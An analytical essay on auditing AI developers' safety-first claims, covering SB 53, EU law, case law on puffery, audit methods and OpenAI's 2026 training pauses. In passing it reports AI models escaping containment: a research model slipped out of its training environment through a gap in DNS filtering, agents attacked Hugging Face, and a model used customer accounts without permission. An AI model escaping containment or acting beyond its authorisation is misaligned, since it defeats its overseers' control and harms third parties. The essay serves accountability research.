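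California also has a law written for AI developers' safety statements, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and forbids them to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and may not mislead anyone about their "implementation of, or compliance with" it.

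The exception protects a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely but carelessly tells the public that all the tests are finished is not protected, and neither is one who makes a plausible statement that she knows to be false. The good-faith condition makes state of mind relevant again, but only what the speaker believed, which is easier to establish than why the company launched.

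SB 53's good-faith exception is harder to apply when people in a company know different things, because the law doesn't settle whose good faith counts. Suppose a product manager deletes the worst test result and lets the chief executive announce that the model passed. The chief executive speaks in good faith, and the company will say that her belief was reasonable. The attorney general could answer that the company's knowledge includes the manager's, as it would under the reasoning of Staub v. Proctor Hospital, an employment case.

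Under SB 53, a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that raised its risk threshold in the week a valuable model reached the old one would therefore have to give a public reason. If that reason was a pretext, the justification might itself be a misleading statement about how the company manages risk. As in the census case, the state could show that the stated reason was false without proving the real one.

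The main weakness of SB 53 is its penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the $200 million at stake in the hypothetical launch. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The heading of Bonta's suit cites the nuisance statute and the Unfair Competition Law, although the latter also covers business practices that break other laws.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about what developers tell regulators. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if, intentionally or negligently, it supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a developer that answered the Commission with a few blog posts and redacted messages, as California says OpenAI answered its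 subpoenas, could be fined for that alone.

An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices covers statements to consumers. A company can break it by claiming to be bound by a code of conduct and then failing to keep a commitment in the code. This applies only if the commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified" rather than aspirational, and if the failure is likely to affect what an average consumer buys.

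### Promises too vague to be false

US courts draw a similar line. They don't hold companies liable for puffery, which is a boast too vague for any reasonable person to rely on. In Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed (1997), a grass seed seller had advertised with the slogan "Less is More" and the claim that its grass needed "50% Less Mowing". The Ninth Circuit treated the slogan as puffery and the mowing claim as a statement that a rival could prove false.

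The nearest precedent for a slogan like "safety comes first" is a long case against Goldman Sachs, which had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first". Shareholders sued after regulators accused the bank of misleading clients about an investment that a hedge fund had helped to design and was betting against. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that judges should consider how generic such statements are when deciding whether they affected the share price. Two years later an appeals court ended the case as a class action, because the statements were too general compared with the specific news that had made the shares fall. As in Musk's case, no court decided whose interests had come first.

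A company takes on more legal risk when it backs general assurances about safety with figures. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's safety statements. Massey had published an injury rate to show how safe its mines were, and the investors alleged that the rate was false. A judge let the case go ahead, and the investors settled for $265 million.

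This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to watch every test run can be shown to have broken its promise if it misses one, but promising only to take safety seriously carries very little risk. SB 53 reduces the advantage of vagueness by requiring a framework. Large developers still write their own frameworks, and a lawyer familiar with the "50% Less Mowing" claim will advise them to include as few numbers as the law allows.

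## How an audit of a safety-first claim could work

A slogan too vague for a court to find false is also too vague to audit. An auditor would have to turn "safety comes first" into a rule the company could break, then check that rule against decisions the company did not choose for the audit.

### A rule that conduct could break

The best place to start an audit is with developers' safety frameworks, because they already contain written rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine developers whose policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, commits the company to having "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires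 safeguards during development.

The word "sufficiently" lets a company decide what is enough after seeing the results, so an auditor would ask the company to write down beforehand which results would stop a release. The invented company's rule could require it to finish any biological weapons test before a launch unless its head of safety signs a waiver. Launching on 1 March with the test unfinished and no waiver would break that rule.

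OpenAI's framework also lets the company's leadership reject safeguards that its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, so a launch against the group's advice could still comply with the framework. An auditor should ask for every rejected recommendation, because each one shows where the people running the business disagreed with the people assessing the risk.

### Finding the conflict cases

Next, the auditor lists the decisions to examine, before anyone knows how they turned out. If she waited for accidents, she would miss nearly all the risky decisions, as in the example of 100 releases. Her list should include launches, decisions to keep training a model, changes to thresholds, and tests that managers refused to pay for. The company can supply most of these entries, but safety staff need a way to add their own directly.

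To pick out the conflict cases fairly, two reviewers could work separately, without knowing whether the safety staff got what they asked for. One reads only the financial forecasts from the time and estimates what the safer option would have cost. The other reads only the safety staff's advice. A decision is a conflict case if the safety staff asked for something expensive.

Suppose safety staff at the invented company made 25 requests in a year, 13 of them cheap and 12 expensive. Managers agreed to 11 of the cheap requests but only 4 of the expensive ones. If managers had just distrusted the safety staff, they would have refused both kinds about equally often, so cost probably explains the difference. The auditor would still have to check that the expensive requests did not concern smaller risks than the cheap ones.

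The estimates should cover the decision-makers' own money as well as the company's. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Sam Altman's personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, so a decision could affect his wealth without changing OpenAI's revenue.

For each conflict case, the auditor then reads the records made at the time, up to the day of the decision. OpenAI has described two kinds of document that would help. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a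 model for good results.

Documents like these would put a company's reasons on record before the outcome is known. But the people who want to go ahead may also be the ones who write them. An auditor should ask how often such documents ended in a refusal, and read the comments the writers deleted from earlier drafts.

### Comparing profitable and unprofitable releases

An auditor can also look for a double standard without reading anyone's messages. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of check for bank lending. It is now called the outcome test, and it compares how often loans are repaid rather than how often applications are rejected. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, then among the applicants it only just accepts, the Black borrowers should repay their loans more often than the white borrowers.

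The same reasoning applies to AI models. If profit influences release decisions, a company will tolerate more risk in a model it expects to earn a lot. Among the models it only just approves, those with high expected revenue should then go wrong more often than those with low expected revenue.

The test works only with these marginal cases, because an average also includes the models nobody doubted, and their number doesn't depend on how strict the company is. The table shows two invented companies. The first refuses any model with more than a 2% chance of a serious fault. The second applies the same limit to low-revenue models but raises it to 4% for high-revenue ones.

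| Company | Models released | Chance of a serious fault | Average | Riskiest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for all | 10 low-revenue | 8 at 0.2%, 2 at 1.8% | 0.52% | 1.8% |
| Same limit for all | 10 high-revenue | 2 at 0.2%, 8 at 1.8% | 1.48% | 1.8% |
| Looser limit for high revenue | 10 low-revenue | 5 at 0.2%, 5 at 1.8% | 1.00% | 1.8% |
| Looser limit for high revenue | 10 high-revenue | 9 at 0.2%, 1 at 3.8% | 0.56% | 3.8% |

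Only the riskiest releases show which company has a double standard, because averages suggest the wrong one. The first company applies one limit to everything, but its averages make it seem to take more risk for money. The second seems more careful with its valuable models on average, even though it relaxed the limit for them.

An auditor could find marginal cases by looking for split votes, waivers and models that passed only after several attempts. Serious faults are too rare to count, since ten releases with a 1.8% risk each have about an 83% chance of producing none. The auditor would have to count something more common, such as how often outsiders broke a model's safeguards in its first month, or ask independent testers to measure the risk again.

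A company could reply that its profitable models are also its most useful ones, and that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. The auditor could test this by checking whether the company accepts similar risks for useful models that earn nothing. The same check could test the claim that hospitals needed a model early.

### Adding up the evidence

These steps will produce evidence that points in different directions. An auditor can combine it by giving each piece a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if safety governs the company's decisions than if profit does. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a ratio below 1 counts against the company. The auditor starts with the odds that safety governs and multiplies them by each ratio in turn.

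The ratios in the table are invented, and the auditor starts at even odds. The mission statement doesn't change the odds because a safety-first company and a company that cared only about profit would both publish one. In the last two columns, the company made its costly delay under threat of a lawsuit, when a company that cared only about profit might well have delayed too.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds so far | Ratio, with legal threat | Odds so far |
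|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheap delay | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Costly delay | 4 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
| Internal rule broken under a deadline | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

Odds of 1.2 to 1 mean a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55%, that safety governs. With the legal threat, the odds are 0.39 to 1 and the probability falls to about 28%. The company's delay was the same in both versions, so the auditor's conclusion depends heavily on what else was happening at the time.

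Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for any given motive, learning about one piece of evidence doesn't make another more or less likely. That assumption would be wrong if both delays were responses to the same scandal. If the auditor counted them as a single event with a ratio of 4, the odds would be 0.8 and the probability about 44%, so this one judgment can move the result from above 50% to below it.

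The method also allows only two explanations, but a real company may put safety first above some threshold and profit first below it, or may be too disorganised to prioritise either. An auditor should therefore publish her ratios and her reasons for them. A reader who thinks the broken rule deserves 0.5 rather than 0.2 can then recalculate the probability as 75%.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

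On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave as reasons its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also used extra computing power, equal to roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitored.

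OpenAI may have paused because it found a serious danger and was willing to give up valuable research time to deal with it. It may instead have paused because it had just caused an embarrassing incident, and a second one would have invited lawsuits and driven customers away. Both motives favoured a pause, so this was not a clear case of safety conflicting with profit.

It is also uncertain how much the pause cost OpenAI. OpenAI said in its newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and in the same issue announced that ChatGPT advertising would expand to 31 more European markets the following week. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the model was on sale by 11 September.

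A shortage of computing power may have further reduced the cost of pausing the training run. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If chips were already scarce in August, the pause would have freed some for paying customers. An auditor could settle this with records of how the company allocated its chips that month, which are harder to write for appearances than meeting minutes.

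The second pause began after a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September by exploiting a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

This pause affected more of OpenAI's work than the August one, which supports the view that OpenAI paused for safety. But it was also the second in two months, so the safeguards OpenAI had in place when it resumed training in August were not good enough. By then California was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival developers. OpenAI would lose much less from a joint pause than from stopping alone, because nobody would overtake it.

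Any company afraid of being sued would stop work after an escape it expected to become public. A pause after a near miss that no outsider was likely to discover would be stronger evidence that safety governs OpenAI's decisions. An auditor should also ask whether any safety staff requested a pause before 20 September and, if so, who refused.

### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest public evidence for its safety-first claim. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company had confirmed it would not release the model.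 The difference matters because a cancellation gives up more revenue than a delay.

OpenAI still gave up less than a flagship's full earnings when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, noted that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It therefore had new products to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It lost roughly the extra revenue that a better model would have earned between October and mid-November.

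The timing is also consistent with OpenAI acting out of concern for its reputation. The news came out a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a day before Altman's speech at OpenAI's annual developer conference. However, The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

A better objection is that the model may have been a bad product. Few customers want an agent that uses their accounts without permission. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He was right to defend the decision, but a carmaker that cared only about profit would also keep that car off the market, so the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's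 motive.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". The most useful comparison would be with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier. If that model clearly passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a fixed standard explains both decisions. If their results were similar, something else changed in September, and growing public pressure would be an obvious possible cause.

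### When a company rewrites its rules

OpenAI published its second safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the new document shows how the company's practices match new laws, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one.

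According to the coalition, only the older framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold and to work with outside evaluators. In the newer one, OpenAI says it "may solicit" outside input. The older rules also apply to models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer ones mostly cover models it has released. Only the newer framework covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

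The difference matters legally because OpenAI can be penalised under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework. On the safety reading, a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious target would set an easier one, so a separate document lets OpenAI retain its ambitious promises. On the rival reading, OpenAI has left its most expensive promises where they are hardest to enforce. On both readings, it separated the documents partly because of liability, and the question is whether it still intends to fulfil the older promises.

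OpenAI's treatment of Astra is mixed evidence. The company paused some work on the model during development, as its older framework would suggest. But it had said it would update that framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, and the coalition found that it had not done so by the time it labeled Astra Critical. OpenAI was therefore deciding which safeguards its most dangerous model needed while preparing to sell it.

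Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times since 2023. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next level of risk so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been a sensible correction to a problem that staff noticed only when they had to implement the standard. It also resembles a company moving its threshold in the week a valuable model reaches it. Knowing when someone first proposed the change would help an auditor distinguish between these explanations.

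Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026. It had promised to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did, and it dropped that unconditional promise. Its stated reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world would be less safe. This could well be true. But the same argument allows Anthropic to go on selling better models, and keeping a promise to stop would cost it more revenue as rivals get closer. Fear of being overtaken is both a safety reason and a commercial one, so evidence that Anthropic's managers worried about competitors would not show which reason motivated them.

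An auditor could learn more from what Anthropic does when a competitor slows down. OpenAI's August pause was a small test of this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This reason differs from the one Anthropic gave in February, though both could be true. OpenAI had also not stopped enough work for long enough to remove the competitive pressure. Not For Private Gain points out that Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems, after someone accidentally left them in an environment that was not isolated, so an auditor would need to check Anthropic's claim about its safeguards.

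### Whether developers kept earlier promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

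The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero. A company can also raise its score by publishing more. An auditor can therefore learn little from OpenAI's first place about how well it contained its agents in 2026.

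The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have promised only what it already planned to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment. An auditor could extend their method by recording what each promise cost to keep. If a developer kept 18 of 20 cheap promises and 3 of 10 expensive ones, its overall score of 70% would hide that it broke most of the expensive ones.

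Companies' reports on themselves are less useful. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the company's progress on promises it made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. An auditor could use the document as a list of claims to check.

### Access and independence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for outside audits of leading developers, with four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend for the most advanced developers in the near term, auditors see more private information and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet carry out audits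 at the top two levels.

They aim to verify safety rather than motive, but would have auditors examine governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. An audit of motive would need all of this, plus forecasts and executives' messages. It would also be unusually vulnerable to deception, because managers who put profit first would know it and have a strong reason to hide it.

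OpenAI's first programme of this kind is much narrower. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

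According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics found the assessors' access far more limited than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

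These limits may be reasonable for studying models, but they would defeat an audit of motive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester said that managers had cut a test short to protect a launch date, OpenAI could probably keep the remark out of the report.

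Apollo did obtain one right that every audit should include. It may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and explain how that refusal or any deletion limits its conclusions. An auditor of motive should likewise end her report by listing the files, people and periods she had no access to, and who refused it. If the forecasts are missing for three of the twelve conflict cases, readers need to know that before they trust her findings on the other nine.

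The company under review can also influence an audit by setting its terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. Allowing time to fix a security hole is sensible, but the choice of areas is more worrying because a company can steer assessors towards questions it expects to answer well.

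Money is the other threat to an auditor's independence, as the experiments with working auditors showed. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, which is some evidence of independence, but a firm that might later sell itself to a client still has a reason to please that client.

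Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an official body to supervise the auditors, and new ways of paying them. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has adopted rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. The plan's contributors have a stake in it, since they include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, who would gain work if audits became compulsory.

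Legislators have started moving toward requiring audits. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Illinois legislators unanimously passed an audit requirement in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law that would build on state laws, including an Illinois bill. A legal requirement would stop a company from cancelling an audit that was going badly, which it can do while audits are voluntary.

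### Staged evidence

Once companies know what evidence auditors look for, they can produce it. A developer could announce a launch date it never expected to meet and then postpone the launch "for safety". Managers could decide to grant something and then ask the safety staff to request it. A company could also delay a product worth $20 million, and publicize the delay, to earn the trust it needs to rush one worth $200 million.

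Staging also weakens the evidence from sincere companies. Suppose a company governed by safety would accept a costly delay in 40% of conflict cases and one governed by profit would accept it in 10%, which gives the ratio of 4 used earlier. If good audits start to win customers or keep regulators away, the profit-governed company has a reason to accept more delays. If it accepts them in 30% of cases, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and a sincere company gets less credit for accepting the same delay.

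Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. An auditor could do this by choosing some of the decisions to review at random, without telling the company in advance which ones. She could also estimate the cost of a delay from forecasts the company made for another purpose, such as a loan application, where managers have less reason to exaggerate it.

Delays that a company never publicised are harder to dismiss as staged, because they earned it no reputation. The two delays that the OpenAI committee requested fit this description, since the public seems to have learned of them only when the committee's chair testified in court. Companies could learn to stage quiet delays for auditors to find, but a company that stages a delay that costs $200 million still loses the $200 million. An auditor should therefore give the most weight to sacrifices that cost a company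 more than any favourable audit report could be worth to it.
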